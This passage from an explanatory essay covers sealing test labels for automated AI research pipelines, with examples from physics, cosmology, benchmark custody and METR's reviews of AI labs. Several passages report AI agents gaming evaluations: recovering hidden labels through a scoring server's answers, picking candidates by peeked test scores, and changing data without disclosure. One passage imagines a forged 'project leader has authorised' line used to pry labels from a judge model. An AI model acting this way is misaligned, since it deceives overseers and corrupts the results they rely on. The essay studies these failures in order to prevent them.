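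Finally, someone has to be able to check the key-holder's work. If the Irvine outsider's figure had been wrong by 0.04 grams, or about 0.1%, the error would have looked like a departure from Newton's law about nine times as large as the smallest the group hoped to detect. Anyone could have found that mistake later by reweighing the mass. Wrong labels or a fault in the scoring code can spoil a machine learning result in the same way, so a second person needs to be able to repeat the scoring.

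The table compares five possible key-holders by these requirements.

| Key-holder | Free of a stake | Out of the pipeline's reach | Limited answers | Complete log | Open to checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pipeline's own code | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| A separate scoring server | Depends on its owner | Yes, except through its answers | If its program enforces them | Yes | Yes, by rescoring |
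| Another AI model | Uncertain | Not reliably | Not reliably | If a separate program keeps it | Partly, with planted cases |
| A colleague on another project | No | Mostly | Yes | If a separate program keeps it | Yes, by an outsider |
| An outside evaluator or public body | Depends on who pays | Yes, if its security is good | Yes | Yes | Only if it can publish its evidence |

### Code, servers and models

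KTeV's hidden offset came from a random number generator in the analysts' own software. A search agent that can read the files can run the same generator, or call the scoring function and print the labels. Encrypting the labels doesn't help if the pipeline needs the password to calculate a score. The pipeline's own code can prevent accidents, such as loading the test data too early, but it can't hide information from the pipeline.

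A separate server keeps the labels on a machine the agents can't open. This is cheap and fast, and anyone judging a pipeline should expect at least this safeguard. The server still has to limit its answers, because the agents in the study by Wen and colleagues used their server's answers to recover the labels of the five examples they were least sure of.

Moving the key to a server protects it from the pipeline, but the laboratory that owns the server still controls the key. An administrator there can read the labels, reset the query counter or score an extra candidate without recording it.

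A short program is more reliable than another AI model at keeping a file secret and counting to 50, since neither task requires judgement. A model costs little, is always available and can judge answers that a simple program can't. But if it has the labels, an agent might persuade it to reveal them, perhaps by writing in a submission that the project leader has authorised a full list of errors. A program that can only return "improved" or "not improved" can't return that list, whatever the submission contains.

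A model may also mark a wrong answer as correct because it shares the pipeline's mistakes, as the correlated errors of AI judges suggest. Models are more useful for checking submissions without seeing the labels. In Anthropic's follow-up study, for example, a model compared each agent's code with its frozen description.

### A colleague in the same laboratory

A key holder from another project can start immediately, understands the data and can sort out a crashed run. The people who kept the muon experiment's clock frequency secret worked at the host laboratory but not on the experiment. That made them independent enough for a measurement from which nobody stood to profit. But at an AI company, people on other projects may own shares in the company and report to the same managers as the researchers.

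A stake in the result can bias an analysis without any dishonesty. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one in a survey of how people used the models (METR, 2026). The survey was part of the report's evidence, and a negative answer presumably supported its conclusion. This looks like an ordinary slip, but people are less likely to notice a slip that favors the result they expect.

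METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because its own tests had since shown that the model couldn't do research in key domains. But it judged that the evidence in Anthropic's report didn't establish that the risk was very low, and it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen no other evidence. An outsider who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have missed that the report's evidence was inadequate.

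Insiders can also mislead by choosing which side of a threshold to mention. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a later Anthropic report, from August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under 2 and added that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. "Less than 2" and "about 2" both describe this number accurately, but they leave very different impressions. A rule written in advance for reporting results near the threshold would have removed that choice.

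### Who could see FrontierMath's answers

Organisations that make benchmarks are natural outside key-holders because they often keep the questions private, but they can hold a key that they don't own. Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, to measure AI models. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms as of early 2025. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 core problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. Epoch AI was still finalising the holdout set, and OpenAI would own those problems and receive their statements but not their solutions.

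Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it could not show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement. In a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong, Epoch AI described a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train models on the material.

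None of this shows that OpenAI misused the problems. However, it had most of the answers to a test that would be used to evaluate its own models, and its competitors did not have the same access. Outsiders had only an unwritten promise that OpenAI wouldn't train on the answers.

The holdout set was a sensible fix, but 50 problems can reveal only a large advantage. If a model solves about half of all the problems, and the holdout problems are as hard as the rest, its holdout score would have to be about 15 percentage points lower than its score on the rest before chance became an unlikely explanation. OpenAI also received the holdout problem statements, so it could in principle have paid mathematicians to solve them. Anyone relying on a private benchmark should therefore ask who owns it, who has seen the questions, who has seen the answers and whether the restrictions are in writing.

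### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 raises a different difficulty, because METR saw a great deal but could publish only part of it. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration came from AI. Between 12 August and 29 October, according to Brinsa, it received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with Anthropic's researchers. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to test the unreleased models itself.

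In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

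Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

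This arrangement divided the two powers of a key-holder, although it was not a blinded experiment. METR could see the hidden material, and Anthropic decided how much of it anyone else would see. Readers therefore have METR's outside check on Anthropic but very little with which to check METR. That matters because METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its own staff disagreed about some of it. A second team with the same evidence might have reached a different estimate, just as the 29 teams reached different estimates from the same football data.

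Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, raises a broader objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because the companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Cotra also thinks safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement.

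The objection is much weaker when the claim has a written test. An evaluator who holds 5,000 labels and reports that a method passed at a threshold fixed in advance exercises hardly any judgement. The report also contains few commercial secrets, so the laboratory has less reason to redact it. When a laboratory states its claim more precisely, an outsider needs to see less and can publish more.

When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part of it. It did neither, but readers who see only the reviews that a company allowed can't tell whether it suppressed others. A veto therefore creates the same selection problem as a pipeline that reports only its best run. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限*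 (2026) that, under newer terms, Anthropic can require cuts in certain categories but can't veto publication.

### Who pays the outsider

An outside evaluator can have a stake too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments, but it does accept free credits to use their models. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which concerned agents at OpenAI, estimates that METR had used about $400,000 of these credits. Credits are less tempting than fees because they pay for experiments rather than the evaluator's salaries, but an evaluator without them might not be able to afford the work.

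Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, although Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. A firm with a contract this large has an obvious reason to avoid upsetting its client. The firm could still hold a set of labels and run an agreed scoring program, because those tasks leave little room for leniency, but it is less suited to deciding borderline cases.

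A public body holding the key would not risk losing a contract with the company. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but bank examiners have legal powers and don't depend on an invitation. A public key-holder with similar powers could demand the log of every attempt, including the failed ones. But it would need staff who understand the experiments, and governments may have a stake in a national company's success.

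Giving the key to an outsider also gives attackers another place to steal it from. METR (2026) describes two attacks on its own systems that year. In March, attackers stole a credential for using public models and spent a substantial amount of credits. In May, others probed its public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. A laboratory should check an outsider's security before handing over labels, and share only what the test requires.

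### Speed and access

An outside key-holder shouldn't delay the search agent, because a server inside the laboratory can score the validation set while the outsider keeps only the sealed test set. Many people in a laboratory will still object that outsiders are too slow. METR's access to Anthropic's data lasted about 11 weeks, while Anthropic's nine agents finished their weak-to-strong search in five days. But METR spent that time interpreting many kinds of evidence. A key-holder with a finished scoring program only has to run it, which takes hours at most for small models.

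A more serious objection is that outside investigators depend on the laboratory for access. METR at first had two days on the premises for its investigation at OpenAI. After METR pointed out gaps in the data in its draft reports, OpenAI provided more data and invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days. METR thought that this greatly improved the report. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered. It was generous with access, but another company could have refused the later visits, and the investigators would have had to publish with the gaps.

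An evaluator is in a stronger position if it writes the sealed questions itself, because the laboratory then can't get a confirmed result without taking the evaluator's test. The laboratory can still test candidates privately on similar questions, which is a legitimate use of validation data.

Someone still has to run the model on the questions. The laboratory can send a small trained model to the evaluator, who runs it on questions that the laboratory never sees. A company won't do that with its most valuable model. The evaluator can instead send the questions and keep the answers, as with FrontierMath's holdout set, but the laboratory could then save the questions and work out the answers before the next test, so any claim after the first that relies on the same set is doubtful.

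### Committing to a key without revealing it

Cryptography can reduce how much the laboratory and the key-holder have to trust each other. A commitment lets a key-holder prove later that the key has stayed the same, without showing it to anyone now. It works as follows:

1. The key-holder puts the labels and the scoring code into one file.
2. A program generates a long random string, which the key-holder keeps secret with the file.
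3. The program joins the string to the file and calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single label:

   fingerprint = SHA-256(random string + file)

4. The key-holder publishes the fingerprint before the search begins, somewhere that records the date and that the key-holder can't edit.
5. After the test, the key-holder releases the file and the random string. Anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with the published one.

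The random string prevents an agent from finding the key by guessing. Suppose the key is an offset between −0.50 and 0.50, in steps of 0.01. Without the string, an agent could calculate the fingerprint of each of the 101 possible values and see which one matched. With 256 random bits added, it would have to guess those as well, which is infeasible.

A matching fingerprint proves that the key-holder did not change the key after publishing the fingerprint. Someone could still have looked at the key, because copying a file leaves its fingerprint unchanged, and the labels could still be wrong. A dishonest key-holder could also publish fingerprints for ten versions of the labels, then reveal only the version that gave the preferred result, so the written plan for the claim should contain exactly one fingerprint.

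Releasing the whole file also uses up the test set. To avoid this, the key-holder can make a separate commitment for each item, each with its own random string. After the scoring, an auditor chooses 50 items at random, and the key-holder reveals only those labels. The auditor checks them against the fingerprints and against the marks that the scoring program gave. If 5% of the marks were wrong, the auditor would find at least one error with probability

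1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

The other items stay sealed. A sample of 50 would often miss a handful of altered marks among 5,000, but those marks could change the score by only about a tenth of a point.

The same kind of fingerprint can protect the log. Each new entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it:

fingerprint of entry k = SHA-256(fingerprint of entry k − 1 + text of entry k)

If an administrator deletes a log entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. The administrator could recalculate them all, so the server should send its latest fingerprint to an outsider every day. But if the administrator scores a candidate elsewhere, on a copy of the labels, the log won't record it.

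### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the machine's owner can't read. An evaluator can use this to test a laboratory's secret model on secret questions. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the loaded scoring program and signs the fingerprint with a key built into the chip. The evaluator checks the signature, confirms that the fingerprint matches the agreed program, and sends the questions and labels encrypted so that only this program can read them. The laboratory does the same with its model. The program runs the test, returns "pass" or "fail", and erases everything.

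If it works as designed, it hides the questions from the laboratory and the model from the evaluator. Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips. The signature shows only which program ran, and the hardware will run that program even if it has a bug that reveals labels. The evaluator should keep the query count, because if the count is stored on the machine, the machine's owner may be able to reset it by restoring an earlier copy of the program's data.

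Secure hardware is worth using when neither side will hand over its secret. If the model is small and the laboratory is willing to send it, secure hardware adds complexity without removing any important risk.

### Dividing the key by what is at stake

None of these sources specifies who should hold which part of a key. The division below is an inference from the requirements and from what happened at Epoch AI, METR and Anthropic.

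A claim is low-stakes if a false result would only waste some of the laboratory's own time and computing. For example, the claim might be used to choose which method to try next on a larger model. A claim is high-stakes if people outside the project will rely on it, for instance to release a model, accept a safety argument or invest.

| Task | Low-stakes claim | High-stakes claim |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the validation set | A server in the laboratory | A server in the laboratory |
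| Keeping the sealed labels | A colleague on another project | Two outside bodies, each with half of the key |
| Fixing the scoring code | A fingerprint in the laboratory's records | A published fingerprint, with a copy that the evaluator runs |
| Keeping the log | The server, out of the pipeline's reach | The server, with a daily fingerprint sent outside |
| Checking the key-holder | A second colleague repeats the scoring | An auditor opens 50 items at random |
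| Publishing the result | The laboratory decides | The evaluator decides, and the laboratory has no veto |

The low-stakes arrangement takes a few hours to set up, but the insiders still have a stake in the result. That is acceptable because the laboratory is the one harmed if it fools itself. The arrangement still needs the separate server, because the pipeline will exploit an exposed key whether or not the claim matters to anyone else.

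For a high-stakes claim, dividing the labels between two bodies means that neither can look early or leak them alone. If the labels are yes or no, written as 1 and 0, one body can hold a random string of the same length, and the other a string that shows where the labels differ from it:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First body holds | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
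| Second body holds | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Where the two strings differ, the label is 1, and where they match it is 0. Either string alone is random and reveals nothing about the labels. But the person who prepares the strings sees the labels and must delete any other copy of them. If one body loses its string, the labels can't be recovered. For an expensive test, a standard method that splits the key into three shares, any two of which can recover it, is safer.

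The laboratory and the evaluator should also agree in writing, before the search starts, on what the laboratory may redact. It can reasonably protect the details of its model and training methods. The agreement should not let it redact the verdict, the number of candidates submitted, the number that failed or the list of people who had access to the key, since publishing them would not help a competitor build anything.

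## Opening the sealed result and auditing the record

Once the method is final and the key is stored securely, someone has to decide when to use the key. Physicists usually open a blinded result in four steps. They check that the analysis meets criteria they wrote while blind, get approval from people who did not do the analysis, run the frozen analysis once on the real data, and publish the result whatever it is. Cosmologists have some of the most detailed rules for this, because they often measure a quantity that already has a well-known value.

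### How cosmologists open a result

One such quantity is S₈, which describes how strongly matter in the universe clumps together. The gravity of the clumps slightly distorts the images of galaxies behind them, so astronomers can estimate S₈ from the shapes of millions of galaxies. They can also predict it from the Planck satellite's map of radiation left over from the early universe. Galaxy surveys tend to give lower values than Planck, and a team that could see its own S₈ estimate while choosing its methods might unintentionally favor methods that move it toward one or the other.

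Miyatake, Sugiyama and colleagues (2023), in *Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Results*, describe how a survey with the Subaru Telescope prevented this. The analysts received three catalogues of galaxy shapes, one true and two false, and analysed all three without knowing which was real. They also hid the central values on their plots and did not compare them with Planck's. This took extra work, but they already had the real analysis when they learned which catalogue was true.

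Before unblinding, assigned colleagues reviewed each part of the code, and the analysts repeated the measurement in more than 30 ways, for instance using only one patch of sky. If a variation moved S₈ by more than half its uncertainty, they used 100 simulated datasets to check whether chance could explain the shift. They also measured how well their model fitted each catalogue.

The collaboration agreed to unblind on 3 December 2022. The analysts first revealed the hidden values, and a few hours later learned which catalogue was true. They had already decided to publish whatever the result and not to change the method. S₈ was 0.763, in moderate disagreement with Planck. They then thought of three more tests, which they listed separately as additions made after unblinding.

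Simulations can also show what results to expect from a sound analysis. Gomes, Sugiyama and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 Results*, estimated S₈ from 100 million galaxies by adding a more complex measure of the distortions to the standard one. While blind, they ran their analysis on 50 simulated datasets and noted the range of three quantities: the quality of the fit, the shift in the estimate when they added the new measure, and the resulting gain in precision. They would unblind only if the survey's results fell within these ranges.

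The p-value for the fit was 0.58 with the blinded data and 0.14 after unblinding. The p-value for the shift went from 0.32 to 0.78. None of these values is unusual. Precision improved by 111%, within the simulated range of 24% to 170%. With only fifty simulations, p-values move in steps of 0.02, so these checks can detect only gross problems.

Sound analyses can fail such tests too. If each of three independent tests rejects 5% of sound analyses, about 14% will fail at least one, so the plan needs to cover what to do after a failure. In *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (2026), one group of galaxies behaved oddly and the analysts couldn't find out why. They dropped the group while still blind, passed all the tests and then unblinded. They couldn't have dropped it to get a preferred S₈, and they showed afterwards that dropping it made little difference.

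The analysts shouldn't decide to unblind on their own. Klein and Roodman suggest making this decision part of a collaboration's internal review, so that a wider group examines the work before anyone knows the answer.

The promise to publish matters because silence is hard to interpret. Lyons (2016), in *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses*, recalls a group that claimed to have discovered free quarks. The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested a blind analysis, and the group published nothing more on the subject. The claim probably didn't survive, but readers can't tell whether a blind analysis found nothing or nobody finished one.

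### Mistakes found after unblinding

*The DECADE cosmic shear project IV* (2025) reports that comparable galaxy surveys have made "minimal-to-no analysis changes" after unblinding. The changes they did make often corrected ordinary mistakes. *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (2018) reports that one set of results had used the wrong Planck data file, and *UNIONS-3500 Weak Lensing* (2026) reports a bug that required rerunning the final calculation.

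In *SPT-3G D1* (2025), an analysis of the same ancient radiation that Planck mapped, several results moved substantially after unblinding, partly because some of the temperature signal had leaked into the polarisation measurements. The blind tests had mainly checked for errors that differed between radio frequencies, and they missed this leak.

Klein and Roodman allow disclosed corrections after unblinding. Suppose physicists open a signal box and find obvious background events because they forgot a selection cut. They can keep the events and report a weaker limit, or apply the forgotten cut and work out how the late change affects the statistics. They may not adjust a cut to remove particular events. Lyons describes a stricter "unwritten rule" that nothing changes after unblinding unless people would think the analysts stupid not to change it. They could make a change, for example, if every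 dark matter candidate had appeared at midnight on the first Saturday of the month.

Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, argues that such allowances reintroduce preconceptions. For example, Klein and Roodman accept that physicists may treat events in the box as background if they look very unlike the expected signal, and Golub replies that this expectation is itself a preconception. Golub also cites the Irvine gravity group, which improved its analysis after unblinding but still published the earlier result, and suggests that the group published a result it knew to be wrong just because that result was blind. Golub concludes that blinding has little place in physics, because the evidence of bias is thin and blinding makes errors harder to find.

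Golub is right that disclosure doesn't remove the bias. People who dislike a result look harder for mistakes in it, so every correction they list may be genuine while errors in the other direction go unnoticed. The SPT-3G case is also evidence that a blind analysis can miss serious errors.

But without blinding, this bias can affect every choice in the analysis. Blinding limits it to changes made after unblinding, which readers can judge if they have a list. Golub's reading of the Irvine case is also doubtful. Klein and Roodman describe the later work as improvements, which doesn't mean that the first result was wrong, and publishing both results let readers see the improvements' effect.

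Klein and Roodman are right to allow corrections, since nobody benefits from a known error. But their minimum requirement, a full description of the procedure, is too weak because readers also need the result from before the changes. In *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (2020), the analysts promised in advance to report the first unblinded result and to put any later analysis in a separate section. The SPT-3G analysts plotted their initial and final results together. In a later study, *SPT-3G D1* (2026), the analysts made small corrections and then also repeated every test they had required before unblinding.

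Hiding the result again also helps when the analysis changes after unblinding. In *First Cosmology Results using Type Ia Supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey* (2018), the analysts blinded themselves again while making several updates after a first unblinding. They still remembered the first result, but they couldn't see how each update changed it. Their main result, a number describing dark energy, rose by 0.024, less than half its uncertainty of 0.059.

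A change is safest if the analysts decide on it before unblinding, even if they make it later. For *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (2017), the analysts decided while blind to fix a bug that affected about 1% of the survey area, and fixed it after unblinding. Gomes and colleagues, however, report changing a statistical formula after unblinding, so readers should examine that change more closely.

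### The same steps for a pipeline

For an automated pipeline, the steps could be:

1. **Fix the code and the criteria.** The plan described earlier already freezes the method, the scoring code and the pass mark. It should also fingerprint every input file. Gomes and colleagues had to correct an earlier blinded analysis that had combined two versions of the file sorting galaxies by distance, and comparing fingerprints could have caught that.
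2. **Rehearse.** The key-holder runs the whole confirming script on old test questions in the same format. *CMB Data Analysis in the example of the POLARBEAR experiment* (2026) shows why. Its analysts had not specified their final steps closely enough and had to write new code after unblinding. They recommend making the whole pipeline reproducible beforehand, then running exactly that.
3. **Check everything that doesn't need the sealed score.** The frozen code should reproduce its earlier predictions on another machine, the baseline should get its usual validation score, and the spread between seeds should be normal.
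4. **Get approval.** Someone who neither built the pipeline nor gains from the result confirms that it has met the criteria.
5. **Run once.** The key-holder makes the confirming run with all the planned seeds and keeps every output, including crashes and low scores.
6. **Publish.** The report gives the first result and the verdict, then a dated list of later changes with the score before and after each one.

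The drop from the validation score to the selection score is a useful check for step 3, like the shifts that Gomes and colleagues tested. In the earlier example of 20 equally good models, the winner scored 82.4% on the validation set and should score about 80% on 1,000 fresh items, give or take 2.5 points. A selection score of 74% would suggest a fault, such as a difference in how the two sets were prepared, and someone should find it before using up the sealed set.

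The pipeline can also write its report before the key-holder opens the result, with separate conclusions for a pass, a failure and an inconclusive test. The UNIONS analysts wrote most of their paper while blind. They disclosed that the main authors accidentally saw the result near the end of the project, and a pipeline's report should likewise list anyone who saw the score early.

When a mistake turns up later, automated pipelines have an advantage over physicists, who can't forget a result. The key-holder can start a fresh copy of the AI agent that has never seen the result. That copy could search for bugs in a mix of passed and failed projects without being told which were which, so it would have no reason to look harder at the failures. Whoever writes the instructions may know the verdicts, so the instructions have to be the same for every project.

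### Why a failure must not guide the next search

If a confirming run fails, telling the search agent what happened and letting it try again would turn the sealed set into a validation set. The two systems that Luo and colleagues tested chose candidates partly by test score when they could see it, so a failed score left in the shared log would probably influence them too. The key-holder should keep the details of a failed run where the agents can't read them until the test set is retired.

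A fresh sealed set for every attempt fixes only part of the problem. Suppose a pipeline submits 20 methods that don't work, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

If the laboratory publishes only that one, readers will see a method that passed a properly sealed test. Klein and Roodman describe the same problem in medicine, where companies could repeat a drug trial until it gave the desired result. Medical journals responded by requiring researchers to register every trial before it starts. A pipeline's sealed tests need a similar register that shows the 19 failures beside the pass. If the laboratory plans 20 attempts, it can also tighten each test, as Li did, so that a useless method passes only 0.25% of the time.

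*Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) describes a project that followed this rule. Its researchers were studying how guidelines for provincial funding calls had changed over time, and had sealed the data from the years they needed for the main test. When the test triggered a stopping rule they had set beforehand, they withdrew the claim instead of reinterpreting the result, and went back to write a new plan.

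### How well an AI auditor finds faults

A report can mislead even when its main result has been confirmed, so someone has to compare the report with what the pipeline did. Luo and colleagues tested whether an AI model could do this. They collected research projects from Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 and looked for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, training on test data, misusing metrics, and reporting only the best results. For each fault, they assembled 200 examples, half of them faulty. When a fault rarely or never occurred in the systems' projects, the researchers inserted it themselves.

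The auditor was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was right 51.4% of the time, about chance, when given only the finished paper, and 74.0% when also given the logs and code. With the logs and code, it flagged 78.3% of the faulty projects but also 30.0% of the sound ones.

That false-alarm rate matters more outside the experiment, where faulty papers are probably less common than sound ones. Suppose that 100 papers in 1,000 are faulty:

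| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty papers flagged (of 100) | 47 | 78 |
| Sound papers flagged (of 900) | 399 | 270 |
| Share of flagged papers that are faulty | 10.5% | 22.5% |
| Share of unflagged papers that are faulty | 9.6% | 3.3% |

Even when the audit includes the logs and code, more than three-quarters of the flagged papers are sound. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 30% to about 9%. A flag based on the paper alone is almost uninformative, because the share of flagged papers that are faulty is then close to the 10% found among all papers.

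The table also assumes that the auditor looks for one fault per paper. When the auditor had the logs and code, its false-alarm rates for the four faults were 42%, 22%, 29% and 27%. If false alarms were independent, an auditor checking for all four faults would flag 77% of sound papers for at least one.

The audit is still useful for deciding what people should read first. If they checked only the 348 flagged papers, they would find 78 of the 100 faulty ones with about a third of the reading. Gemini 2.5 Flash is now well out of date, and a current model would probably do better, but the key-holder should measure the current model's false-alarm rate on the pipeline's own work before relying on it.

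Some flags on work presumed sound may point to real problems. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* examined 20 of an auditor's flags on scientific code that had passed its tests. Some pointed to real differences between the code and its description, and others to contradictions in the benchmark's instructions. The paper did not establish how many were true defects.

It makes sense to start with checks that need little judgement. The audit in *ScientistOne* (2026) reruns the submitted code with the official scoring program and compares the score with the one in the paper. People can then examine the rest. In *FARS* (2026), reviewers compared AI-written papers with their code, logs and raw outputs, and found numbers they could not trace and methods that differed from the code.

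When an audit flags a result, the auditors should question the people responsible for the pipeline and give them a chance to answer before anyone announces an error. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) reports that the organisers of a project to reproduce conference papers withdrew their claim that one result was wrong because their reproduction had compared running times in different units.

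### What the logs add, and what they leave out

A pipeline can automatically save every program, seed, score and crash. Human teams can't provide such a complete record, because a physicist may try a cut, dislike the plot and delete it without counting it as an attempt. The full record helps most with detecting selective reporting, where the evidence is in the attempts that the paper leaves out. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, the auditor caught 32% of selective reporting cases from the paper alone and 67% with the logs and code. Logs and code also revealed the runs, described earlier, in which pipelines had made undisclosed changes to their data.

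However, Luo and colleagues warn that their method may miss misconduct that never appears in the logs. In some of their examples, they inserted the fault into the code and altered the logs to match, so the logs contained evidence of it. A real pipeline may leave no such evidence, especially if the agent writes its own log. The log of one search also doesn't show whether the developers abandoned earlier searches, or whether someone chose the task because a private trial had gone well.

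An independent record of computing use can expose some of these gaps. Suppose the cluster charged a project for 800 hours and the project's logs cover only 650. The developers should be able to explain the missing 150 hours, which is enough time for 75 two-hour training runs. But a model that memorized a test answer during training can repeat it without using extra computing time or opening a file, so even a complete log can't show that the test questions were new to it.
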